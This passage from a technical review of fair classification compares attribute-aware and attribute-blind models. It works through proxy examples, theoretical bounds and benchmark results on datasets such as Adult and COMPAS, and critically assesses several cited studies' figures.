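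| Chance | Proxy points to | People in A | People in B | P(A given x) | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 40 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Accept half |
| 0.8 | B | 10 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | Accept |
| 0.6 | A | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | B | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Accept |
| 0.2 | A | 24 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.62 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | B | 6 | 48 | 0.11 | 0.21 | Refuse |

The unconstrained rule accepts 30 more people in A than in B. Refusing the twenty 0.6s who look like A narrows this gap with the least loss of accuracy. It reduces the difference to 18 and loses 4 expected correct decisions. The next best step is to refuse half of the 0.8s who look like A, 22 people, which closes the rest of the gap and loses another 13.2 expected correct decisions. The rule then accepts 34 people in each group, and its accuracy is 67.4%.

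Those 22 people include two members of B, whom the proxy misclassifies. Another four members of B are among the people refused with a score of 0.6. Nobody in B gains a place, so B's acceptance rate falls from 40% to 34%. The best rule that uses the attribute could instead raise it to 50%, with an accuracy of 71%.

The loss from blindness depends on the strength of the proxy:

| Proxy is right for | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
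|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best blind accuracy | 55.0% | 60.2% | 64.7% | 67.4% | 69.4% | 71.0% |

A proxy that is right half the time is useless, and one that is always right is equivalent to s. A proxy between these extremes raises accuracy, although it adds no information about anyone's chance of success beyond the rule's other inputs. Lipton and colleagues warn that this gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. A feature that would be pointless in an unconstrained model can raise the accuracy of a constrained blind model by 12 points.

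### Why order within a group can break

In the example with the proxy, the blind rule accepts sixteen members of B with a 0.6 chance of success and refuses two with a 0.8 chance. In A, it accepts four people at 0.6 and refuses twenty at 0.8. An aware rule with one cut-off per group never prefers a weaker candidate to a stronger one in the same group, but the blind rule can, because its cut-off depends on features that vary within the group. A strong candidate who resembles the other group can face a cut-off higher than their chance of success, while a weaker candidate who is typical of their own group faces a much lower one.

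The same happens when the model predicts a number. Divol and Gaucher show that, for two groups and under mild conditions, the most accurate blind regression with demographic parity depends on x only through two quantities. One is η(x), the best unconstrained prediction. The other is Δ(x), a signed measure of how strongly x suggests each group, which is proportional to

P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B

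This is the same expression that gave the expected effect of a decision on the gap. It is positive when x is more typical of A, negative when x is more typical of B, and 0 when x is equally typical of both. The prediction depends only on η(x) and Δ(x), so two people with the same η(x) can get different predictions if their values of Δ(x) differ, even if the features that separate them have no bearing on the outcome.

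In the worked example without the proxy, suppose a blind model must predict each person's chance of success, and its predictions must have the same distribution in both groups. If it gives a single prediction to each type of person, it must give the 0.8s and the 0.2s the same one, because these two types make up the same share of A as of B only when combined. The most accurate choice is their joint average, 0.46, while the 0.6s keep their prediction of 0.6. The model therefore ranks the 0.8s, who are the best candidates, below the 0.6s and level with the 0.2s.

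Withholding the attribute can also prevent a developer from using one fair score for every cut-off. With an aware model, the developer can train one fair score and apply any cut-off to it, and the resulting classifier is optimal for the corresponding balance between wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. Divol and Gaucher prove that this works for blind models only if the optimal decisions are nested, meaning that anyone refused at a low cut-off is also refused at any higher one. They construct problems in which this condition fails. In such cases, a lender that adjusts its cut-off as the economy changes might need to retrain its blind model each time.

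### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated these effects with a simulated employer that had always hired on work experience alone, ignoring hair length. They generated 2,000 candidates, half of them women, and used 70% for training. According to the paper's text, women had longer hair than men and averaged 5 years of experience to men's 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The printed formulas instead give the longer-haired group more experience, but the reported results make sense only if the text is right.

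They then trained the blind linear classifier of Zafar and colleagues to equalize hiring rates. It nearly succeeded, with a p-% of 105%, by favoring applicants with long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired in the past, lost their places because they had short hair, while several men gained places because they had long hair.

Without the sensitive attribute s as an input, a linear model that must give men and women the same average score has to use hair length to offset men's extra experience. Men average six more years of experience, and women average 9.7 more units of hair length (17.5 versus 7.8). The average scores match only if each unit of hair counts as much as about 0.6 years of experience. With s as an input, the model could instead shift all women's scores by the same amount and give hair no weight.

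Employers are unlikely to use hair length as an input to a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues also ran the experiment on the roughly 9,000 real master's applications mentioned earlier. Faculty reviewers had recorded whether each applicant was good enough to admit. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a disparity by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. (The formula printed in the paper would change three quarters.) They trained on half of the applicants and tested on the rest.

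In these data, the other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59), mainly through differences in the share of women by country and field of interest. The constrained model still relied on these differences. Most of the decisions it changed were close to the cut-off. It tended to reject applicants whose other features suggested they were male and to admit those whose features suggested they were female. Although the constraint was intended to help women, 5 of the 43 applicants the model changed from admitted to rejected were women.

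Five people are too few to estimate how often this harm occurs, and the bias in the labels was artificial. But the study shows that the harm can occur with ordinary features and a real applicant pool. It also shows that a constrained model still sorts people by apparent gender when it has only a weak proxy, though less accurately.

The study compared a blind method with an aware one that set a separate threshold for each group. The unconstrained model had a p-% of 71.4%, and the blind method could not get above 77.6%. At the same accuracy, the group-specific thresholds did negligibly better, at 78.3%, but they could reach about 100% by giving up less than 1% of accuracy. The blind method used a linear model and a smooth substitute for the acceptance rates, so its 77.6% ceiling does not apply to blind rules in general. The comparison therefore reflects both the effect of withholding gender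 and the limitations of one algorithm.

### How large the loss can be

The worked example assumes that the decision maker knows every probability. A developer who must estimate them from data incurs a further loss. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) bounds this loss for aware and blind classifiers by comparing each trained classifier with the best possible rule of its own kind. The loss is therefore in addition to any difference between the best aware and blind rules, such as the one between 67.4% and 71%.

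For equal opportunity, their bound on this extra error has three sources:

- sampling error in the measured disparity
- error in the estimated probability of a positive label
- error in the estimated effect of each decision on the disparity

The first and third errors are scaled by a multiplier that plays the same role as λ in Menon and Williamson's rule. If the classifier receives s, this multiplier never exceeds 1, however small the permitted disparity α. Without s, the multiplier grows in proportion to 1/α in some populations. The third error also tends to be larger without s, because the classifier must then estimate group membership as well.

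Hou and Zhang also prove a lower bound: in the worst case, and apart from logarithmic factors, no blind method that reliably satisfies the constraint can avoid this growth, unless α is so small that sampling error outweighs it. If the constraint is too strict for the amount of data, the extra error may not shrink towards zero. These results concern the least favourable populations, so they do not predict the loss on any particular dataset. The worked example has the same pattern in a milder form, with λ equal to 0.6 for the aware rule, 0.73 for the blind rule with a good proxy, and at least 1.4 without the proxy.

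Their simulation gives a sense of scale. It had five features, 1,000 records for fitting the model and another 1,000 for adjusting it to the constraint. The table gives the error rates, with those of the trained models averaged over 100 runs:

| Permitted DEO | Aware, best possible | Aware, trained | Blind, best possible | Blind, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 17.0% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
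| 0.14 | 15.7% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 31.2% |

The blind model starts with much higher error, partly because s is evidence about the label in this simulation, so the effect of the constraint is the change down each column. As the permitted DEO falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the trained aware model's error rises by 1.3 points and the trained blind model's by 5.9. Most of the blind model's increase would remain even with unlimited data, because the error of the best possible blind rule rises by 4.6 points.

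On the Adult data, withholding sex, the sensitive attribute, barely reduced the same method's accuracy. When the permitted DEO was between 0.04 and 0.10, the error was 15.0% or 15.1% both with and without sex as an input. The theory predicts a small loss here because 32,000 records were available for fitting and adjustment and the other features reveal most people's sex.

### Training with smooth substitutes

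Training on smooth substitutes for error and disparity can add a further loss. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* shows that if a pair of substitutes leads to the optimal decisions in the blind setting, it also does so in the aware setting. The paper also bounds a model's shortfall from the best value of the true objective, given its shortfall on the substitute objective. This bound is at least as tight for aware models as for blind ones. For a blind logistic model with the covariance penalty of Zafar and colleagues, a shortfall of 0.02 on the substitute objective implies a shortfall of at most 0.1 on the true one.

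This guarantee is about training, and it does not mean that the aware model always trains more easily. The logistic method requires η − λ(P(A | x) − π_A) to lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. Otherwise, the penalty can outweigh the accuracy term, and the objective has no minimum. Because an aware model knows the group, its P(A | x) is always 0 or 1, as far as possible from π_A. In the worked example, the aware rule needs a λ of 0.6, which gives a value of −0.1 for members of A with a 0.2 chance of success. The blind rule with the proxy needs a larger λ, 0.73, but its values stay between 0.08 and 0.88. The guarantee would therefore cover only the blind model in this case.

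The paper also reports a case in which a blind model reached near-parity with almost no change in error. The model predicted serious late payment from the records of 150,000 borrowers, with age under 25 as the sensitive attribute. It used age in training but not at prediction time. Without a fairness penalty, its detection rates for late payers differed by 12.7 percentage points between younger and older borrowers. With λ at 0.9, the difference was 0.15 points, and the weighted error was 0.0399, compared with 0.0401 without the penalty. Raising λ to 2 overshot and produced a difference of 49 points.

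The result for λ = 0.9 is imprecise. Only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and the published shares imply that about 217 of them paid seriously late, so a detection rate measured on this group is uncertain by several percentage points. The experiment also had no comparison model that used the attribute, so it shows that withholding the attribute can do little harm, but not that the attribute would have been useless.

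### Is inference more acceptable than direct use?

Lipton and colleagues argue that blind methods undermine their own purpose. If treating people differently by sex is wrong, treating them differently by apparent sex seems no better, and a blind model also makes mistakes that a model with the true attribute would avoid. They add that a blind model whose features determine the sensitive attribute exactly should be as legally suspect as a model that uses the attribute directly.

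Defenders of blind methods can reply that inferring a sensitive attribute from permitted features may be acceptable even where using it directly is not. A blind rule gives the same decision to any two people with the same permitted features, and nobody looks up an applicant's sex or race to decide which standard applies. The developer considers the groups only when designing the rule, much as an employer might choose a fairer test before knowing who will take it. Lipton and colleagues themselves note that such advance design fits a US Supreme Court ruling on employment tests, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, although the legal status of proxies is a separate question.

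The reply is stronger when the features are themselves relevant to the decision. Giving more weight to one kind of work experience than another is easier to defend than rewarding hair length, even if both changes narrow the gap. Menon and Williamson's formula does not make this distinction because it uses only the two probabilities. A developer who wants to respect the distinction must choose the permitted features before training and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

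Divol and Gaucher point out that the law may prohibit using the sensitive attribute directly, or that the attribute may be missing at prediction time. The alternatives to a constrained blind model are then an unconstrained model or a different set of features. In the worked example, a lender without access to s could not use the aware rule, which has 71% accuracy, so it would compare 67.4% accuracy and equal acceptance rates with 76% accuracy and a 30-point gap.

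## What do tabular benchmarks show when the attribute is added or removed?

The guarantees for attribute-aware models apply to the best possible rules, so in practice an aware model could still do worse than an unaware one. The most useful experiments therefore compare the same method trained on the same data with and without s as an input, and report both accuracy and disparity.

### One classifier on five datasets

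Donini and colleagues ran such a comparison with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin on either side. They used a linear version and a kernel version, which allows curved boundaries, and trained each with and without their constraint on the groups' average scores. Besides COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, they tested Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 279 features for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, and Drug, a survey of drug use. The table gives accuracy and DEO for the kernel version:

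| Dataset | No constraint, without s | No constraint, with s | Constraint, without s | Constraint, with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.75 / 0.11 | 0.79 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.80 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.01 |
| German | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
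| Drug | 0.81 / 0.22 | 0.82 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.07 |

Without the fairness constraint, adding the sensitive attribute usually raised both accuracy and disparity. On Adult, accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and the DEO doubled from 0.09 to 0.18. On Drug, the DEO also doubled, but accuracy rose by only one point. With the constraint, adding the attribute again raised accuracy on Adult by four points, from 0.77 to 0.81, while the DEO stayed at 0.01. Both accuracy and DEO improved on Arrhythmia, COMPAS and Drug, and neither changed on German Credit.

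An organization that currently withholds s and imposes no constraint would compare the first column of results with the last. On every dataset, the constrained model with s had less than half the DEO of the unconstrained model without it, and its accuracy was between one point lower and four points higher.

Most of the differences between the two constrained models are small compared with the variation between runs. Donini and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times on every dataset except Adult and reported standard deviations. On Arrhythmia, accuracy rose by four points, with standard deviations of five and nine points for the two models. On Drug, the DEO fell by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On COMPAS, it also fell by 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.02 without s and 0.03 with s. No difference on the four datasets with repeated runs exceeds the larger of its two standard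 deviations. These standard deviations describe single runs. An average of ten runs is more precise, but it is hard to say how much more because the runs reuse the same records.

The Adult results have no standard deviations because the dataset comes with a fixed test set. That set contains 16,281 people, so the choice of test records can explain less than one point of the difference in accuracy. The DEO is less certain because only about 590 women in the test set earned over $50,000, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.02.

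The accuracy figures for Adult also look less impressive next to a trivial baseline. About 24% of the people in Adult earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.76 and a DEO of 0. Without s, the constrained kernel model barely beat this baseline, at 0.77, and the constrained linear model fell below it, at 0.75. With s, the kernel model reached 0.81 and the linear model reached 0.77.

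Much of this weakness comes from the method. Hou and Zhang's classifier was about 85% accurate on Adult with or without sex as an input. Their limit on the DEO was looser, but the contrast suggests that the four-point gain depends heavily on this SVM and constraint.

The way Donini and colleagues chose each model's settings adds further uncertainty. They shortlisted all settings whose accuracy was more than 90% of the best setting's, then took the one with the lowest DEO. If the best setting had an accuracy of 82%, one with 74% could still be chosen, so this step alone can make two models differ by several points of accuracy. On COMPAS, for instance, the constrained linear model with s had an accuracy of 76%, while the more flexible kernel model had 73%.

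The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The study also ran the linear SVM and the classifier of Zafar and colleagues with and without s. Adding s did not lower accuracy or raise the DEO in any of the fifteen comparisons (three constrained methods on five datasets). The clearest gain was for the linear SVM on COMPAS, where accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.76 (with standard deviations of 0.01) and the DEO fell from 0.07 to 0.04.

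Access to s did not help every method. On COMPAS, the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues lowered the linear SVM's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.67 and raised its DEO from 0.15 to 0.21. On Adult, they reduced the kernel SVM's DEO only from 0.14 to 0.11. With more than 30,000 training records, thresholds should come much closer to equal true positive rates, so the implementation was probably faulty.

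Donini and colleagues included only datasets on which an ordinary SVM had a DEO above 0.1, and discarded several others, including Heart and Diabetes. Adult meets this criterion only if the SVM is given s as an input. The results therefore apply to problems with a large gap. Where the gap is small, the constraint changes few decisions, and including s helps less.

### Comparing models at equal disparity

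When the same group of researchers extended the method to predicting numbers, adding the sensitive attribute s had a mixed effect. In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil predicted crime rates in the Communities and Crime dataset, where the groups were communities with larger and smaller black populations. They also predicted the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, where the groups were female and male students.

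To measure disparity, they divided the range of outcomes into ten bins. For each bin, they took the people whose true outcome fell in it and compared how often the model put members of each group in the right bin. The table gives the average percentage error and the resulting disparity for the constrained models:

| Data and model | Without s | With s |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, linear | 10.5% / 0.11 | 9.5% / 0.12 |
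| Crime, kernel | 9.0% / 0.11 | 8.7% / 0.12 |
| Students, linear | 24.2% / 0.15 | 21.8% / 0.19 |
| Students, kernel | 14.1% / 0.06 | 12.9% / 0.07 |

Including the sensitive attribute s lowered the error and slightly raised the disparity in all four rows. The increases in disparity were consistent in direction but well within the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. The pattern was the same when the sensitive attribute was a number, such as a student's income.

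A blind model could also reduce its error by accepting more disparity, so these rows alone do not show which model is better. The paper's results for looser constraints allow a fairer comparison. When the blind linear model for students was allowed the same disparity as the aware one, 0.19, its error fell to 23.7%, still 1.9 points above the aware model's. The aware kernel model for students had both lower error and lower disparity than the blind one, which had an error of 13.9% at a disparity of 0.09.

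The results were similar under stricter constraints, with twenty bins instead of ten. Disparity was the same with and without s in three of the four comparisons, and error was lower with s in all four, by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. So at equal disparity, the models that used s were more accurate in this study, although some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

### One model or one per group

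A developer can also use s by fitting a separate model to each group. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compared this with a single model that ignores s when it predicts. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Records in the smaller group | Features | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 10,771 | 14 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 227 | 128 | Race |
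| COMPAS | 3,373 | 1,455 | 19 | Race |
| Default (Taiwanese credit cards) | 30,000 | 11,888 | 24 | Gender |
| Law School | 27,478 | 12,079 | 36 | Gender |
| Sentencing (length of prison sentence) | 5,969 | 385 | 17 | Gender |

The training objective included a penalty on disparity instead of a fixed limit. The penalty is based on differences in predictions between pairs of people, one from each group, with more weight on pairs with similar true outcomes. For yes-or-no labels, only pairs with the same label count. The "individual" version penalizes the squared difference between the two predictions in every pair. The "group" version averages the differences before squaring, so an advantage for one group in some pairs can cancel an advantage for the other group in other pairs.

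On most datasets, using one model for both groups or a separate model for each made little difference to how much accuracy fell when disparity was reduced. The loss varied far more between datasets. It was small on COMPAS and Sentencing, but grew steadily on Law School and on Communities and Crime as disparity was reduced. The exceptions were Law School, where a single model lost considerably more accuracy under group fairness than separate models did, and Adult, where it lost considerably less under individual fairness.

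The Adult result seems to contradict the containment argument, since two separate models can always copy a single one. The explanation may lie in how Berk and colleagues measure cost. Their "price of fairness" is

PoF(α) = lowest error with at most α times the original penalty ÷ error without a fairness penalty

The original penalty is the one incurred by the unconstrained model. A price of 1.05 at α = 0.5 means that halving the penalty raises the error by 5%. Each setting has its own unconstrained model as the starting point, so the two prices are percentages of different errors and refer to different levels of disparity. Suppose the results were as follows:

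| | One model | One model per group |
|---|---|---|
| Error without a fairness penalty | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Original penalty | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Error after halving the penalty | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Price of fairness at α = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.125 |

The separate models have lower error and a lower penalty both before and after the change, but their price of fairness is higher. Berk and colleagues warn that this can happen.

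The effect becomes unavoidable under the strictest constraints. As the weight on fairness grows, all of their models approach the same constant prediction for everyone, so separate models that start with a lower error must end with a larger increase in error. This could explain the Adult result even if using s has no disadvantage.

The normalization can also favour separate models. If they start with more disparity than the single model, halving that disparity leaves them with a looser target. The Law School result is therefore not clear evidence for using s either. Settling the question would require plotting actual error against actual penalty for both settings.

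### Thresholds against a blind classifier

Lipton and colleagues repeated their admissions experiment on five public datasets. They trained an unconstrained score without s, then used s to set a threshold for each group. The rival was the blind classifier of Zafar and colleagues, tuned to the highest p-% it could reach. The last column gives the p-% that thresholds achieved at the rival's accuracy:

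| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Unconstrained: accuracy, p-% | Blind with constraint: accuracy, p-% | Thresholds: p-% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Gender | 0.85, 31% | 0.85, 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 0.89, 82% | 0.89, 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit | Gender | 0.82, 88% | 0.74, 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 0.87, 65% | 0.86, 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 0.80, 49% | 0.79, 84% | 100.2% |

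Thresholds came much closer to parity on four datasets. On Marketing, both methods essentially reached it.

Some of this advantage reflects failures of the constrained classifier. On Income, the constraint lowered the p-% from 31% to 29% instead of raising it. On Credit, it reduced both accuracy and the p-%, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the method's approximations. About 23% of the people in the Credit data defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be about 77% accurate, compared with 74% for the constrained classifier. The thresholds were also set to match that 74%, which allowed an eight-point drop in accuracy, so their perfect ratio is unsurprising.

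The employee dataset is too small for a precise comparison. The test half contains 735 people, and the blind classifier predicted that only about 70 of them would leave. A ratio based on counts this small has a standard error of more than 15 percentage points.

The two methods may also have been tested differently. Lipton and colleagues appear to have set the thresholds directly on the test records, since the ratios fall between 100.0% and 100.4%. The blind classifier was fitted to satisfy its constraint on the training records and then tested on new people. Thresholds fixed before testing would probably also have missed parity by a few points.

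The competing method's constraint can fail because groups with equal average scores can still have different acceptance rates. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, attribute this to the scores having no upper or lower limit, which lets a few extreme scores make the averages equal.

Their alternative uses a steep curve to convert each score into a number between 0 and 1, which approximates the jump from refusal to acceptance. If every converted score lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap between the groups' average converted scores is at most ε, the true gap in acceptance rates is at most ε + γ. On Adult, a neural network trained with this kind of constraint reached a p-% of 80% with 81.4% accuracy on the training data. Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data.

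That p-% is far above the 29% in Lipton and colleagues' table, although it came with lower accuracy. It shows that a constraint imposed during training can reach a demanding target on Adult, but it does not show what a blind model could do, because the network's formula includes s. In the same experiments, tightening even the covariance constraint changed the ratio, though the researchers could not predict which ratio a given limit would produce.

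Most of the 24-point gap on Income therefore probably comes from the weakness of the rival method. Adult's other features reveal most people's sex, so a good blind method should approximate group-specific thresholds fairly well. Hou and Zhang's results on Adult support this, although they measured equal opportunity instead of acceptance rates. The theorem that thresholds are optimal still holds, but the table is weak evidence of how much accuracy or parity a well-trained blind model must give up.

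### A newer comparison with several attributes

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) runs each method in both the aware and the blind setting, which avoids the problem of comparing different methods. It tests two new methods, one applied during training and one afterwards, and two established ones. The experiments use Adult and COMPAS, first with one sensitive attribute and then with the four groups formed by combining race and gender.

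The gap between the aware and blind versions was wider on COMPAS, and the paper suggests that the small sample was responsible. This is plausible because half of the 5,278 COMPAS records were reserved for testing and half of the remainder for tuning, which left about 1,300 for fitting the probabilities. A blind method with four groups must estimate the probabilities of eight combinations of group and label, so it has about 165 records per combination on average. An aware method is given each person's group and only has to estimate the probability of the label.

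Another possible explanation is that a blind model has less from which to infer a person's group on COMPAS, where the version used has seven features, than on Adult, which has 108 columns when gender is the only sensitive attribute. If so, the gap would remain even with unlimited records, as it did in the worked example with a weak proxy. The experiments with one sensitive attribute also used different base models, logistic regression for COMPAS and boosted decision trees for Adult, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

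The new methods usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than the established ones, and their advantage was greatest in the blind setting. Some of the loss in performance that earlier studies attributed to withholding s may therefore have come from using a poor blind method. On COMPAS, the version applied during training did better than the version applied afterwards, although both are designed to find the same optimal rule.

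Small differences in DEO on COMPAS may be sampling noise. The test set has about 2,600 people, and if roughly half have a positive label, a measured DEO has a standard error of about 0.03. That is as large as the improvement Donini and colleagues found when they added s, although they averaged over ten runs.

### What Adult and COMPAS can show

Adult is large enough to measure small differences in accuracy, but it is an easy case for blind models because its other features reveal so much about sex. If withholding sex reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult, the same may not hold for a lender whose records contain only weak proxies. A large loss of accuracy on Adult is more likely to indicate a poor blind method.

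In the Adult dataset, "acceptance" means only that the model predicts an income above $50,000; nobody in the data was applying for anything. An unconstrained model becomes more accurate when it receives sex as an input, partly because women in the data earned less. That gives a bank little evidence about whether sex would help it predict repayment. Researchers can use Adult to test whether an algorithm satisfies a constraint and how much accuracy it loses, but not whether anyone would be better off as a result.

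COMPAS concerns real decisions, but its labels are a more serious problem because they record arrests rather than reoffending. If adding race makes a model more accurate on these labels, the model may be better at predicting reoffending or at predicting where the police make arrests, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. A DEO of 0 has the same weakness, because it means only that error rates measured against the recorded arrests are equal.

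The meaning of the DEO on COMPAS also depends on which outcome a study treats as positive, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity under one choice while violating it under the other. If reoffending is the positive outcome, equal opportunity requires the model to flag the same share of reoffenders in each group. If non-reoffending is the positive outcome, it requires the model to clear the same share of non-reoffenders in each group, which is closer to ProPublica's complaint about non-reoffenders who were wrongly flagged.

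Results on datasets with the same name are not always comparable. Berk and colleagues used 3,373 COMPAS records with 19 features to predict violent crime, whereas the 2025 study used 5,278 records with seven features to predict any reoffending. Berk and colleagues' Law School data have 27,478 records grouped by gender, while Khatti and colleagues used 20,798 grouped by race. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* says that COMPAS's small number of features makes the causal relationships among them more fragile, and fairness methods therefore harder to apply. Changing the features could therefore affect the measured value of including s as much as changing the method.

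Larger collections of tasks could reduce the dependence on these two datasets. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models that are trained on many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one. Its tasks from US census surveys vary the outcome to predict (five options, including income, employment and travel time), the sensitive attribute (gender, age or race) and the state (eight options). All combinations would make 120 tasks, and the paper adds 12 from six other benchmarks.

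Running the same method with and without s on such a collection would help separate the two explanations for the COMPAS gap. Researchers could reduce the number of records while keeping the features fixed, then remove features while keeping the number of records fixed, and see which change makes s more useful.

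## Can an estimate of the attribute replace the true one?

A lender may know the sex of its past borrowers but be unable to ask new applicants, or be barred from using their answers. It could instead guess an applicant's sex from the other features, x, and give the guess, g(x), to a model f designed to take the true value. Researchers call such a guess a *plug-in estimate*. The finished model, f(x, g(x)), depends only on x, so it is attribute-blind. The best blind rule uses the probability of group membership instead of a yes-or-no guess, and the plug-in model cannot outperform it. But an ordinary blind model with a simple formula may fall well short of that rule, so the plug-in model can outperform the ordinary one.

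### Group models chosen by a guess

Oneto and colleagues built a method on this idea. They wanted models that also work well for small groups, so they measured accuracy within each group and averaged the results. On Adult, this gives women and men equal weight, although two thirds of the records belong to men. They compared three ways of training a linear classifier:

- A *single-task* model has one set of weights for everyone.
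- *Independent* models have separate weights for each group, learned only from that group's records.
- *Multitask* training, the compromise mentioned earlier, learns shared weights w_0 together with weights w_s for each group.

Multitask training minimizes

θ·L(w_0) + (1 − θ)·mean L_s(w_s) + ρ[λ‖w_0‖² + (1 − λ)·mean ‖w_s − w_0‖²]

Here L(w_0) is the loss of the shared model, L_s(w_s) is the loss of group s's own model on its own members, and the means run over the groups. The constant θ balances the shared model against the group models, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ divides that penalty between keeping the shared weights small and keeping each group's weights near the shared ones. The preprint by Oneto and colleagues has ‖w_s‖², which would not tie the groups together, in place of ‖w_s − w_0‖². The conference version corrects this.

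The groups' positive examples must have equal average scores, as in Donini and colleagues' method, but each group now has its own model. For two groups, the condition is w_1·u_1 = w_2·u_2, where w_s is the weight vector of group s's model and u_s is the average feature vector of that group's positive examples.

To avoid needing a person's true sex at prediction time, Oneto and colleagues used the sex predictor mentioned earlier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They then retrained the multitask models with predicted sex in place of true sex. The system scores each new person with the weights for their predicted sex. Based on the published error rates, it applies the men's weights to about 11% of the women and the women's weights to 13% of the men.

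The table gives group-averaged accuracy and DEO on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

| Model | No constraint | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, without s | 80.2% / 0.11 | 75.7% / 0.03 |
| Shared multitask, without s | 83.4% / 0.13 | 81.8% / 0.06 |
| Shared multitask, with s | 83.9% / 0.13 | 82.4% / 0.04 |
| Independent group models, true s | 74.6% / 0.17 | 69.7% / 0.08 |
| Multitask group models, true s | 89.7% / 0.14 | 88.1% / 0.03 |
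| Multitask group models, predicted s | 88.9% / 0.10 | 87.4% / 0.01 |

Under the constraint, the group models with predicted sex were 5.6 points more accurate than the shared model without s, and less than a point behind the group models with true sex. They also had the lowest DEO in the table. On COMPAS, replacing true gender with predicted gender lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 82.1% and the DEO from 0.07 to 0.01.

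Predicted sex adds no information that x did not already contain, so the extra accuracy must come from the more flexible formula. A shared linear model gives income or education the same weight for everyone, while the plug-in system uses a random forest to select one of two sets of weights for each person. A flexible blind model, such as boosted decision trees, can also vary a feature's weight from person to person, so it might gain much less from a plug-in estimate.

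Oneto and colleagues suggest that the DEO fell because the guess of a person's sex is least reliable near the decision boundary, where it matters most. The random forest was right for only 75% of people there, compared with 87% overall. They argue that this makes the choice of group model partly random, so women and men are treated more alike. But the group models differ partly to satisfy the constraint, so using the wrong one could also reopen a gap.

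### How far to trust the figures

The paper contains several inconsistencies, and the published version repeats most of them. In the text, 1 stands for true s and 0 for predicted s, but the paper's tables reverse this. The table above follows the paper's tables, which agree with its written conclusions. According to the text, independent models also did better than the single-task model, but in the results they did worse by more than five points.

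Some of the numbers are hard to believe. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult would be right for about 89% of women and 70% of men, an average of 80%. The independent models did worse than this. Without a constraint, the women's model was right for only 74% of women, although it was trained on thousands of women's records. The multitask group models were right for 91% of women and 93% of men, or about 92% of everyone. Lipton and colleagues and Hou and Zhang both reached only about 85% on Adult. For the single-task model, the paper reports an accuracy of 85.4% for men and 81.2% for women but an average of 80.2%, which is lower than either figure.

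The results for race are also suspicious, because they are nearly the same on Adult and COMPAS even though the datasets differ in task, size and number of racial groups. With true race and a constraint, the group models had 90.4% accuracy and 0.03 disparity on Adult, and 90.0% and 0.03 on COMPAS. With predicted race, they had 89.2% and 0.01 on Adult, and 89.0% and 0.01 on COMPAS. The other rows match almost as closely. The 0.01 disparity on Adult would be surprising even without this match, because the measure adds up every group's deviation from the average rate, and the smallest racial group has only about 100 people in the test set. Even if a quarter of them were high earners, changing the decision for one high earner would move that group's true positive rate by 0.04.

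For gender, the fall in DEO from 0.03 to 0.01 is about the size of the sampling error. It's also unclear whether the paper measured the disparity of its plug-in models between true groups or between predicted groups. The single-task model without s and without a constraint does not use sex when it predicts, yet its DEO falls from 0.11 to 0.09 when predicted sex replaces true sex. This could be because sex affected how the records were weighted in training, or because the gap was measured between predicted groups, which would tend to make it smaller.

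The results suggest that using a guess of the attribute to choose which group's model to apply can improve on a single linear formula. They are weak evidence that a guess reduces disparity as well as the true attribute does. A developer should reproduce the accuracy gain before relying on it.

### Why parity between guessed groups is not parity

Replacing the true attribute with an estimate can go wrong, as in the earlier worked example, where the proxy is right for 80% of each group. For every type of applicant, the group the proxy indicates is the more likely one, so it is also the best guess of the applicant's group.

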